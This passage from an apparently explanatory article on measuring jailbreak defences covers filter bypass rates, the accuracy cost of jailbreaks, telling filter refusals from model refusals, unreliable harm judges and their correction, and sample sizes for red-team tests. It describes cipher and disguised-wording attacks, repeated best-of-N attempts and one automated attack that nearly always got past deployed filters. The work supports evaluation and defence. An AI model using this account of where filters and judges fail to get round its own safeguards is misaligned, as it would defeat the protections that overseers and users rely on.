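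RoboSafe's hazard rate is also low largely because it blocks almost everything. With GPT-4o it blocked 91% of the safe instructions, and the agent completed 11.33% of the safe tasks. When the classifiers were also given the camera image, they blocked less. Llama Guard's average bypass rate when checking instructions rose from 40.00% to 54.46% and the hazard rate from 20.10% to 28.55%, while false positives fell. The pattern was the same for both classifiers, at both stages and with both agents. The researchers suggest that a picture full of ordinary household objects dilutes the warning signs in the text.

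### What evasion costs the attacker

The attack itself can reduce usability, the last factor in the chain. If an attacker disguises a request, the model has to work out what it means, solve the problem and often disguise the answer as well. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Each question has four options, so the first result is not much better than the 25% or so expected from guessing.

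*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this loss its name. Judging whether a bomb recipe would work takes expertise, and it is hard to say how good the recipe would have been without the attack, so the researchers used maths and biology questions with known answers and made models refuse them. They did this with an instruction, with extra training or, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, by rewording school maths problems to be about things like bombs, which set off the model's own refusals. As a control, they also reworded the problems to be about things like unicorns, to check that strange wording alone wasn't causing the errors.

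They then attacked the models and marked the answers. If $A_0$ is the original model's accuracy and $A$ is its accuracy under attack, counting only replies that aren't refusals, the tax is

$$\text{jailbreak tax}=\frac{A_0-A}{A_0}$$

Leaving out refusals separates the second factor of the chain, whether the model complies, from the fourth, whether its answer is any good. The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally gets 94% of the school maths problems right, so a 92% tax would leave it with about 8%. Attacks with similar success rates often had very different taxes. Two attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer over 99% of the reworded problems, while the model's accuracy fell by up to 26% across the attacks tested.

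Multiple-choice tests understate the largest losses. The Llama model scored 79.2% on the four-option biology questions, and guessing alone would score about 25%. The measured tax could therefore hardly exceed 68%, even if the attack had wiped out all of the model's knowledge.

Some attacks reduce the accuracy of a model's answers much more than others, partly because of how they alter the question. In Nikolić and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell most under attacks in which a second language model rewrites the prompt, even though the researchers had told that model to leave the question itself alone. Filling the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions had little effect on accuracy.

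How much accuracy a jailbreak costs also depends on the model. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 attacks on five of Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of biology and other science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking effort, lost 7.7%. Most of the attacks used ciphers, and the weaker model often failed because it couldn't decode the question. In a sample of transcripts, success at decoding was strongly correlated with success at answering (0.79).

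Performance also fell more on tasks that need more reasoning. The average loss across all the models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a biology set that mostly tests recall. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because they had only five question sets. The disguise may use up capacity that the model needs for the problem, but they didn't test this. In a preliminary experiment on a task with many steps, the average loss for a version of Opus 4.6 was 40%.

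Attacks that added more tokens also tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Length is probably a proxy for complexity, since the prompts full of examples in the 2025 study were long but reduced accuracy only a little.

The two studies disagree about capable models. Nikolić and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the tax was no lower for the larger ones. The difference may come from the attacks. A stronger model can learn to read a cipher, but it can't recover a detail that another model dropped while rewriting the question. For each attack, Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They calculated accuracy over all the questions, so any refusal would count as lost ability.

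The newer result is more worrying for defenders because one automated attack in the 2026 study got past Anthropic's deployed filters nearly every time with very little loss of accuracy. Most of the other attacks rarely got past the filters, however much accuracy they lost. Cunningham and colleagues had already warned that such uneven losses suggest attackers can find attacks that reduce accuracy less. Zhu and colleagues recommend that companies not rely on lost capability when they argue that a model is safe to release. Both studies of the tax measured how well a model can still reason under attack using harmless questions, so they don't show how useful it would be for a real weapon.

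### Which layer stopped the attack?

To measure each stage separately, a tester has to know which one stopped each failed attack. An outside tester often can't tell, because a filter's stock refusal may look just like the model's own.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, show how much a single refusal count can hide. They placed WildGuard, a filter that reads only text, in front of two open models that accept text and images, and sent each combination 100 attack prompts. Then they divided the refusals between the filter and the model:

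$$\text{filter's share}=\frac{\text{filter blocks}}{\text{filter blocks}+\text{model refusals}}$$

When the harmful request was inside an image, the filter received only a harmless placeholder and blocked nothing, so its share of the stopped prompts was 0% and every refusal came from the model. When the filter received a disguised text request as the attacker sent it, it blocked 28 to 30 prompts and the model refused another 34 to 44, for a filter share of 41% to 45%. In a third setting, the filter received the plain request behind the disguise and blocked 98 prompts, for a share of 99%.

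A filter in live use would not receive that plain request, but testers can give it to the filter by accident. The reference code for one of the defences has a single field for the prompt, so it can't distinguish the attacker's prompt from the original request in the test set. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in four other published testing programs.

Knowing whether the filter or the model refused matters most when a company changes its model. When requests were placed inside images, InternVL3-8B, one of the open models, looked safe behind either of two filters. All 100 responses were refusals behind a filter that also reads images, and 91 were refusals behind a text-only filter. The image-reading filter produced 99 of the 100 refusals, but the text-only filter produced none of the 91. Pixtral-12B answers such requests much more readily. Attacks on it succeeded 60% of the time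 with no filter, 59% and 61% behind two text-only filters, and 2% behind the image-reading filter.

The share has its own bias in the filter's favour, because the filter acts first and is credited with stopping requests that the model would have refused anyway. In the invented example, this applies to 12 of the 50 prompts that the input filter blocked.

Zhang and colleagues could separate the filter's refusals from the model's because they ran the filter themselves. They knew its exact refusal message and counted only exact matches as filter refusals. A blocked prompt never reached the model, so no refusal could be counted twice. Using open models also ruled out a hidden provider filter. For models behind a company's API, they counted an empty reply as a refusal, though a provider's filter may have caused it.

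Some providers supply part of the missing information. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's block arrives with the stop reason "refusal" and a policy category, a failed input check arrives as an error, and the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. This doesn't quite match the company's *Refusals and fallback* guide, in which classifier blocks and the model's own refusals share a stop reason. A careful tester would therefore save the full response.

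The block also comes back as a technically successful response, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. Anthropic warns that refusals will continue if the tester stays in the same conversation without removing the turn that triggered the block. The tester might then record several blocks caused by one message.

Fully attributing a result to the filters or the model requires records from inside the system. For each attempt, the operator would have to log each filter's score and decision, whether the request reached the model, which model answered, and what it wrote before any output filter acted. These logs still wouldn't show how the model would have responded to a prompt that the input filter blocked. To test that, the tester needs access to the model with its filters switched off.

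## Who decides whether an answer was harmful?

Unlike the bypass rate, the model attack success rate and the end-to-end success rate require a judge to decide whether each answer was harmful. The judge can be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, a general language model, a rubric or a group of people. Two judges can give very different success rates for the same model under the same attacks.

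### Five kinds of judge

| Judge | Harmless answers it may count as harmful | Harmful answers it may count as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | Nonsense and evasions without a listed phrase | Answers that apologise first and then help |
| Trained classifier | Alarming language with little content | Answers in an unfamiliar style |
| General language model | Empty answers that sound compliant | Harmful detail framed as education |
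| Rubric | Long answers that collect points by volume | Harmful methods that the rubric doesn't list |
| Human experts | Confident instructions that wouldn't work | Details that matter only to another kind of specialist |

A phrase list, such as the one Gao and colleagues used, can miss a harmful answer that contains an apology. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) describes replies that first decline to help with illegal activities and then give useful technical details. A phrase list counts such replies as refusals. It also counts a page of gibberish as a successful attack, because gibberish contains no apology.

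HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two test sets from 2024, came with automated judges that assess an answer's content. HarmBench's judge is a classifier trained from Meta's Llama 2, and StrongREJECT's gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. Researchers still use both, but newer studies have cast doubt on the high agreement with human raters that developers of such judges had reported.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing the style of the answers could raise a judge's false-negative rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. When they altered harmful answers specifically to get past the judge, some judges classified every one as safe.

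A general language model needs only written instructions to judge answers, but the verdicts depend on which model the tester picks. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju had Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 judge the same 150 answers, and the two agreed on 76.6%. Haiku tended to miss leaked information when the answer came with an educational disclaimer.

Human experts can weigh context better, but they are slow and expensive. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey of jailbreak research, describes a procedure in which four experts rate each text separately, and the text is labelled harmful if all four judge it harmful. A study that counted only unanimous verdicts would have few false alarms but many misses. If each expert recognised 90% of harmful answers, independently of the others, all four would agree on only 66% of them.

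Human raters also follow a definition of harm, and these definitions differ. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, raters scored how far the model complied, regardless of whether its information was correct, so instructions that would fail in practice could count as harmful.

### How often do judges agree with people?

Agreement with a human rater means less when human raters disagree with each other. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) checks GPT-5-mini as a judge on 288 answers. The model agreed with one human on 82.3% of them and with the other on 81.2%, while the two humans agreed with each other on only 76.0%. With yes-or-no labels, these figures imply that the model matched the humans on about 92% of the answers they agreed on. The other 24% of answers had no agreed human verdict to compare with the model's.

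A judge's agreement figure, like a filter's accuracy, depends on the mix of answers. In StrongREJECT's human-labelled set, 21% of the answers are successful jailbreaks, so a judge that called everything harmless would be right 79% of the time. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) therefore reports an F1 score, which is high only if the judge flags most of the jailbreaks and most of its flags are correct. Plain language-model judges scored between 0.07 and 0.58 out of 1, depending on the model, and the paper's proposed judging method scored between 0.61 and 0.69. The plain judges look much better when measured by average distance from the human score, which was about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.39 for StrongREJECT's own grader.

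How often a judge agrees with people also depends on the model under attack. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of many-turn jailbreaks, a GPT judge agreed especially poorly with people on answers from DeepSeek and Qwen3. The GPT judge raised far fewer false alarms than the other main judge but agreed with people less often, so it must have missed more of the harmful answers. Two newer judges gave attack success rates about 30% apart for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.

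*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the worst results. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench questions, and collected 6,642 human labels. They tested four judges on a subset in which half the answers were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. HarmBench's classifier was right as little as 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unaltered harmful questions, and at most 58% of the time on Gemma-27B's. JailJudge, another of the four, would have done poorly on Llama's answers at any threshold. It scored between 0.48 and 0.64 there on a measure of how well a judge separates harmful from harmless answers, where 0.5 is chance.

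These figures make the judges look worse than they would in an ordinary test. To save work, the researchers labelled only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged. That removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and kept harmless answers that StrongREJECT had already misjudged. It also left out harmful answers that StrongREJECT had missed, so the audit can't show how common those were.

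The audit is more direct evidence about StrongREJECT's judge. Of the 6,642 answers the judge flagged, people rated 1,437 (22%) as harmful. The paper gives this share as 78%, but it appears to have swapped two percentages, since it also reports that answers become rarer as the harm rating rises.

### How Anthropic's rubric works

Asking a model "is this harmful?" leaves the standard vague. Anthropic instead compares each answer with what a model without safeguards would have written. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the forerunner of the 2026 paper on exchange classifiers, describe the procedure:

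1. A model without refusal training answers each forbidden question.
2. A language model lists the key information that these answers usually contain. The list is the rubric, and each question has its own.
3. A language model checks the attacker's answer against the rubric and gives points for the criteria it meets.
4. The testers compare the score with the average score of the unguarded answers.

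If $R$ is the attacker's score and $\bar{R}_0$ is the unguarded average, the answer counts as harmful when

$$R\ge c\,\bar{R}_0,\qquad c=0.5$$

Suppose a rubric has 12 criteria and unguarded answers meet 8 of them on average. An attacker's answer then counts as harmful if it meets at least 4.

The choice of one half as the cut-off strongly affects which answers count as harmful. An answer would need to meet only 2 criteria at a cut-off of 25%, but 8 at a cut-off of equal detail. In Anthropic's first public red-teaming campaign, in which outsiders attacked the system for prize money, nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half cut-off. At equal detail, no report contained answers to more than five. For a later automated test, Sharma and colleagues used a 25% cut-off and required at least two distinct harmful topics, so a success rate from that test isn't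 comparable with one at the half cut-off.

The number of criteria an answer must meet to be harmful depends on the attacker. An expert who lacks one detail could benefit from an answer that meets a single criterion, while a beginner might need one that meets them all.

The automated test also used one language model to turn disguised answers into plain English, another to remove refusals, and a final one to confirm that the answer addressed the original question. Without these steps, a judge might pass encoded answers as harmless.

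Sharma and colleagues report that the most successful participants mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading rubric instead of getting around the filters. Some reworded the question to sound so harmless that the answer lost much of its use, and others drew out very long answers that met the rubric's criteria through sheer volume. The researchers believe that many high-scoring answers were much less helpful than those from a model without safeguards. The rubric also did not reliably separate ordinary scientific knowledge from information that would help an attacker.

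Rewording also lowered success rates. When the researchers gave a random sample of the campaign's prompts to a model with no safeguards, about 16% of the answers met the half cut-off. With both filters and ordinary refusal training, 0.5% did. The safeguards therefore cut the success rate by about 97%. Assuming that every prompt would have succeeded without them would put the reduction at 99.5%.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

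A tester who knows how often the judge is wrong can correct the success rate. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless answers that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{observed rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

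Suppose a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.97 flags 5% of the answers. The corrected rate is

$$\frac{0.05+0.97-1}{0.90+0.97-1}=\frac{0.02}{0.87}\approx 2.3\%$$

In a test with 1,000 answers, about 23 are harmful and 977 harmless. The judge misses 10% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones, so it flags about 21 harmful answers and 29 harmless ones. More than half of these 50 flags are false alarms because there are over 40 times as many harmless answers as harmful ones.

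Even if no attack succeeded, this judge would report a success rate of about 3%, which makes good filters look more alike than they are. Observed rates of 5% and 3.5% look fairly similar, for example, but the corrected rates are 2.3% and 0.6%.

The error reverses at high rates, when the judge has more harmful answers to miss and fewer harmless ones to flag. Lee and colleagues show that the observed rate is too high whenever the true rate is below

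$$\frac{1-\text{specificity}}{2-\text{sensitivity}-\text{specificity}}$$

and too low above it. For this judge, the dividing line is 23%. The same judge can therefore overstate the success of attacks on a well-guarded product and understate it for a bare model, which makes the filters look less effective than they are.

At low rates, the correction depends heavily on specificity. If the true specificity were 0.96 instead of 0.97, the corrected rate would fall from 2.3% to 1.2%, and at 0.98 it would rise to 3.4%. Lowering sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 would raise the corrected rate only to 2.6%.

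Testers estimate both values from answers that people have labelled, so the uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected rate. With 1,000 attack answers and a labelled set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers, Lee and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the example runs from 0% to 5.8%. Labelling 1,000 harmless answers instead of 100 would narrow it to between 0.4% and 4.4%. Their method starts with a small pilot, such as ten answers of each kind, and uses the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two kinds.

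The formula can also produce a negative rate, which researchers usually replace with zero. Such a zero means only that the judge is too inaccurate to measure the rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a judge that compares scientific peer reviews. That judge misjudged 3 of 94 negative examples, so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%. With one fewer mistake, the cutoff would have been 2.1%.

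*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. On a set split evenly between harmful and harmless answers, a judge that is right 54% of the time has a denominator of 0.08, so the formula multiplies any error in the observed rate by 12.5. Several judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were right about 54% of the time.

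Reusing one set of labels for several models also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them. The formula still works if the new test has a different share of harmful answers, but not if the new answers are harder to judge. Since *A Coin Flip for Safety* and *MultiBreak* both found that judges' accuracy varies between models, testers should label a fresh sample from the model and attacks they are testing.

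*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the observed success rate by the share of the judge's flags that are correct. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful answers the judge missed. In the example above, it would give 2.1% instead of 2.3%.

In one comparison in that paper, the correction reversed the ranking of the attacks. An attack that tries many slightly altered versions of a prompt had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The attack made up to 10,000 attempts per question, and each answer was another chance for a false alarm. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would flag about ten in 10,000, and the usual scoring counts a question as answered after one flag.

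### Partial answers and weighted scores

All the rates so far treat harm as yes or no, but Dhahbi and Thimmaraju grade it in four levels. They collected 3,312 answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had Claude Sonnet 4 assign each one a level from 0 (a full refusal) to 3 (full compliance with extensive harmful detail). The weighted success rate is the average level across all answers, divided by 3.

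| Level | Share of answers | Weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: full refusal | 28.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 1: refuses but reveals some specifics | 7.0% | 1/3 | 2.3 |
| 2: gives most of the information | 41.7% | 2/3 | 27.8 |
| 3: full compliance | 22.6% | 1 | 22.6 |
| Total | 100% | | 52.7 |

The paper gives 41.7% as the combined share for the two middle levels, but its results for the individual models match that figure only if it is the share for level 2 alone.

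Dhahbi and Thimmaraju count only level 3 answers as successes, which gives a yes-or-no success rate of 22.6%. They describe the weighted score of 52.7% as a vulnerability 2.3 times higher, but that score is an average severity, not the share of attacks that succeeded. A model that complied fully with 52.7% of attacks and refused the rest would get the same weighted score, though it would give complete answers more than twice as often.

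The gap comes mostly from which levels count as a success in the yes-or-no rate. If level 2 also counted, the rate would be 64.3%, higher than the weighted score. The raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted even partial compliance with caveats as harmful, so they would probably have counted many answers that Dhahbi and Thimmaraju's yes-or-no rate leaves out.

Spacing the weights equally is also a choice. It counts three partial leaks as equal to one complete answer, which may be wrong if an attacker needs the complete instructions. Reporting the share of answers at each level lets readers apply their own weights.

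The researchers gave the study's judge model the category of harm instead of the original prompt, so that how serious a request sounded wouldn't bias it. This meant the judge couldn't check whether an answer addressed the particular request. It agreed with manual labels on 91% of 100 answers. The judge was also one of the three models tested, and it scored safest on both measures. The overall agreement rate doesn't show whether it was more lenient towards its own answers.

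### When the judge and the filter miss the same answers

A filter and a judge do similar work, and sometimes the same kind of model does both. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests LlamaGuard-3 as a judge, while Wang and colleagues' household-robot benchmark uses a version of Llama Guard 3 as a filter. If a tester used one model in both roles, with the same text and threshold, every answer that passed the filter would also be judged harmless, so the measured end-to-end success rate would be 0% no matter how many harmful answers got through.

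Partial overlap has a similar but milder effect. Suppose 1,000 attacks produce 20 harmful answers that pass the filters, a true end-to-end success rate of 2%. A judge that recognises 90% of those answers finds 18. A judge similar to the filter might also recognise 90% of all harmful answers, but only 30% of those the filter missed. It would find 6 of the 20, and the tester would report a success rate of 0.6%.

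The correction formula doesn't solve this if the tester measured the judge's sensitivity on all harmful answers. Even with no false alarms, dividing the measured rate of 0.6% by a sensitivity of 0.90 gives 0.7%, about a third of the true rate. The tester needs the judge's sensitivity on harmful answers that passed the filter.

Some evidence suggests that automated judges make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three of the judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on answers that all the other judges got wrong. On some questions the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong, so a majority vote would not have helped.

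Overlap also depends on how the models work. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attacks, a probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. They had trained all three on similar data, so the difference probably comes from the probe's access to the protected model's activations. They were choosing filters to combine, but the same reasoning applies to choosing a judge for a filter. A rubric may also help, since the judge can use it to check for specific information instead of relying on a general impression of harm.

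The surest check is to have people read a random sample of the answers that passed the filter and the judge labeled harmless. This matters even when the judge finds no problems. In one batch from *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customer transactions, the automated judge found no defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction formula gives an estimated defect rate of zero or less for that batch, whatever the judge's specificity.

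## How many attempts does a reliable estimate need?

A tester needs about 1,800 attempts to measure a bypass rate of 5% to within one percentage point. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts with no bypasses. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent. In jailbreak tests they often aren't, so a test with thousands of attempts can be less informative than one with a few hundred independent attempts.

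### Three things that vary

Each attempt combines a forbidden goal, an attack method that turns the goal into a prompt, and an answer that the model generates partly at random. A test with 400 attempts might use 400 goals once each, 40 goals with ten attacks each, or 4 goals with 100 answers each. The last test covers only four goals, and collecting more answers for them would not show how the filter handles other goals.

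The choice of attack can matter far more than the number of goals. Xin and colleagues tested attacks on Mistral-7B with OpenAI's classifier, using the same 417 goals, and report pass rates from 0% for one optimised-text attack to 64% for one disguised-wording attack. With that many goals, the error due to chance is less than five points for either figure. More goals would make both figures more precise but wouldn't show how the filter performs against a new attack. The study used well-known published attacks, not a random sample of what attackers use, so no confidence interval covers the attacks left out.

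A trained classifier normally gives the same prompt the same score every time, so repeating a prompt adds nothing to a test of an input filter. Repetition can change the result for an output filter, because the model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

### Confidence intervals

Suppose 21 of 417 attempts get past a filter, with one attempt per goal. The bypass rate is 5.0%, but another 417 goals of the same kind would probably give a slightly different count. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For an observed rate $\hat p$ and $n$ independent attempts, the Wilson method, which works well for low rates, gives

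$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

With 21 bypasses in 417 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the bypass rate runs from about 3.3% to 7.6%. Xin and colleagues report their rates to two decimal places without intervals, so a reader who sees 0.05 in their tables has to calculate this range.

If none of the 417 attempts gets through, the observed rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. A true rate of about 0.7% would still produce no bypasses 5% of the time, as solving $(1-p)^{417}=0.05$ shows, so 0.7% is the 95% upper bound. The rule of three approximates this bound as $3/n$ for $n$ attempts. The bound is much higher for individual categories of harm. The 417 goals cover ten categories, or about 42 goals each, and if no attempt succeeds on 42 goals, the upper bound is about 7%.

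Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a test would find nothing at various true rates:

| True rate | 250 attempts | 520 attempts | 2,100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. Finding no bypasses on AdvBench is good evidence against a bypass rate of 1%, but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%, which would produce the same result 95% of the time.

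Comparing the bypass rates of two systems takes more attempts than putting an upper limit on the rate of one. Kaur finds that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per system for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts per system, the chance is 22.6%.

Testing both filters on the same goals can help if the tester keeps the result for each goal. Suppose one filter misses 21 of the 417 goals and another misses 29. The strength of the evidence that the filters differ depends on how many misses they share, which the bypass rates don't show. If they share 20 misses, they disagree on only ten goals, and the second filter missed nine of those. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. If they share none, they disagree on 50 goals, split 21 to 29, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time.

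### Many variants of one goal

Testers often enlarge a test by rewording each goal. A filter that detects the subject of one version will probably detect it in most of the others, so each extra variant adds less information than a new goal would.

The standard correction divides the number of prompts by the *design effect*. For $m$ variants per goal and a correlation $\rho$ between results for the same goal,

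$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the 417 prompts consist of about ten variants of each of 42 goals. If the correlation between variants of the same goal is 0.1, the prompts are worth about 219 independent ones, and the interval around 5% widens to between 2.8% and 8.8%. At a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 76, and the interval runs from 1.9% to 12.5%. Kaur warns that putting the effective number of prompts into an ordinary interval formula gives only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

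Sampling several responses to each prompt causes the same problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the share of harmful responses could be from 0.24% to 1.22%.

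When an attacker adjusts each prompt based on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains 100 prompts. A second trial must start over with a different person or random seed and use no knowledge from the first. Counting the 100 prompts separately would make the test look 100 times larger than it was.

A single failed campaign can be strong evidence that a system is acceptable if campaigns of that kind usually beat unsafe systems and rarely beat acceptable ones. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign beats 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failure cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead beats 85% of acceptable systems, one failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and five failures provide less evidence than one failure in the first case. To estimate the success rate against unsafe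 systems, a tester has to run the same kind of campaign on a system known to be unsafe. Kaur notes that laboratories often have such reference models but almost never publish the result.

### When the attacker tries again

Filters with the same average bypass rate of 1% can behave very differently. The table gives the share of prompts that pass at least once in an invented example. In the first row, every attempt has a 1% chance of passing. In the last row, 1% of prompts always pass and the rest never do.

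| | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt passes 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| Half pass 2% of the time, half never pass | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| 1% always pass, the rest never pass | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If a tester sends each of 417 prompts once, the expected result in every row is about four bypasses, with the same confidence interval. The average bypass rate is enough to predict how often an attacker succeeds by picking a new prompt at random each time, but not by repeating one prompt. In all three cases, 100 random picks have a 63% chance of producing at least one bypass.

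To tell the cases apart, the tester has to repeat each prompt and count its bypasses separately. With ten tries per prompt, all three cases produce about 42 bypasses. These come from about 40 different prompts in the first row, about 38 in the second, and about four in the last. The difference between the first two rows becomes clear only after many more tries.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues found the same effect in real models in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). They sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 models, without a separate filter, and collected 49 answers per prompt at each of 49 settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. The success rate on a single try stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. Many prompts became less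 likely to succeed on any one try, while more prompts had some chance of success.

Researchers usually count an attack as successful if at least one of several tries works, which fits an attacker who needs only one harmful answer. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a stricter rule, which requires every try to succeed and so measures how dependable the attack is. Over ten independent tries, a prompt that works half the time would meet the usual rule 99.9% of the time and the stricter rule 0.1% of the time.

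### Predicting thousands of tries from a hundred

Running every goal thousands of times is expensive, so researchers have developed ways to predict the result from a smaller test. If goal $i$ has probability $p_i$ of success on each try, the expected share of $N$ goals broken within $k$ tries is

$$S(k)=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^k$$

The chance that a goal resists all $k$ attempts falls exponentially with $k$, but the average across goals can fall much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using jailbreak results for 159 HarmBench prompts. Attacks on easy goals succeed early, leaving the goals with tiny success probabilities. If there are enough of these, the share of unbroken goals falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which had no such group of hard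 goals. Every prompt succeeded against it within the attempt budget, and the average attack success rate rose faster than a power law would predict.

The hardest goals therefore determine the forecast, but they are also the hardest to measure. If a goal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt, 100 attempts will produce no successes about 90% of the time, so the goal will look impossible. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time.

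Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by fitting a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to the goals' success probabilities. Its parameter $\alpha$ describes how the probabilities are spread near zero. From a test with $k$ tries per goal, they predict the share broken within a larger number $K$:

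$$S(K)\approx 1-\bigl(1-S(k)\bigr)\left(\frac{k}{K}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose attacks succeed on 40% of goals within 100 tries. The formula predicts that this share will rise to 70% within 1,000 tries if $\alpha$ is 0.3, and to 90% if $\alpha$ is 0.8. One sentence in the paper contradicts the formula by linking a small $\alpha$ to rapid growth.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, with 159 HarmBench goals. They ran each goal 10,000 times to establish the true rates, then used 100 of those tries to predict the success rate at 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that treats goals with no observed successes as impossible. The largest error was about six points, a prediction of 82.5% for a true rate of 88.6%. The method underestimated more often than it overestimated, which is more dangerous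 for a company relying on the forecast.

The method assumes that attempts are independent and that the Beta curve fits. Nine of the 12 combinations passed a statistical check of the fit. The basic formula also implies that every goal breaks with enough attempts. Feng and colleagues note that safety filters may make some goals unbreakable, and give a version of the formula that levels off below 100%. Their experiments don't test that version, and none put a separate filter around the model, so the measured errors may not apply to a filtered product.

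When the total number of tries is limited, testing more goals usually gives a better estimate than trying each goal more times. With roughly 8,000 tries in total, Feng and colleagues' average error was 2.15 points for 159 goals with 50 tries each and 2.27 points for 40 goals with 200 tries each. (The paper gives this total as about 80,000, which is ten times too high.) In a simulation with 10,000 tries, they estimated $\alpha$ most precisely with about ten tries on each of 1,000 goals.

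Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, also fit a Beta distribution, but spend more tries on the goals that have proved hardest. They criticise the common method of fitting a straight line to success rates on logarithmic scales, because the points come from the same tries and so are not independent, and because the trend over a few tries may differ from the trend over many. Their predictions were at least as accurate as those of earlier methods for every model and budget they tested, but the benefit of concentrating on hard goals was clear only in simulated data.

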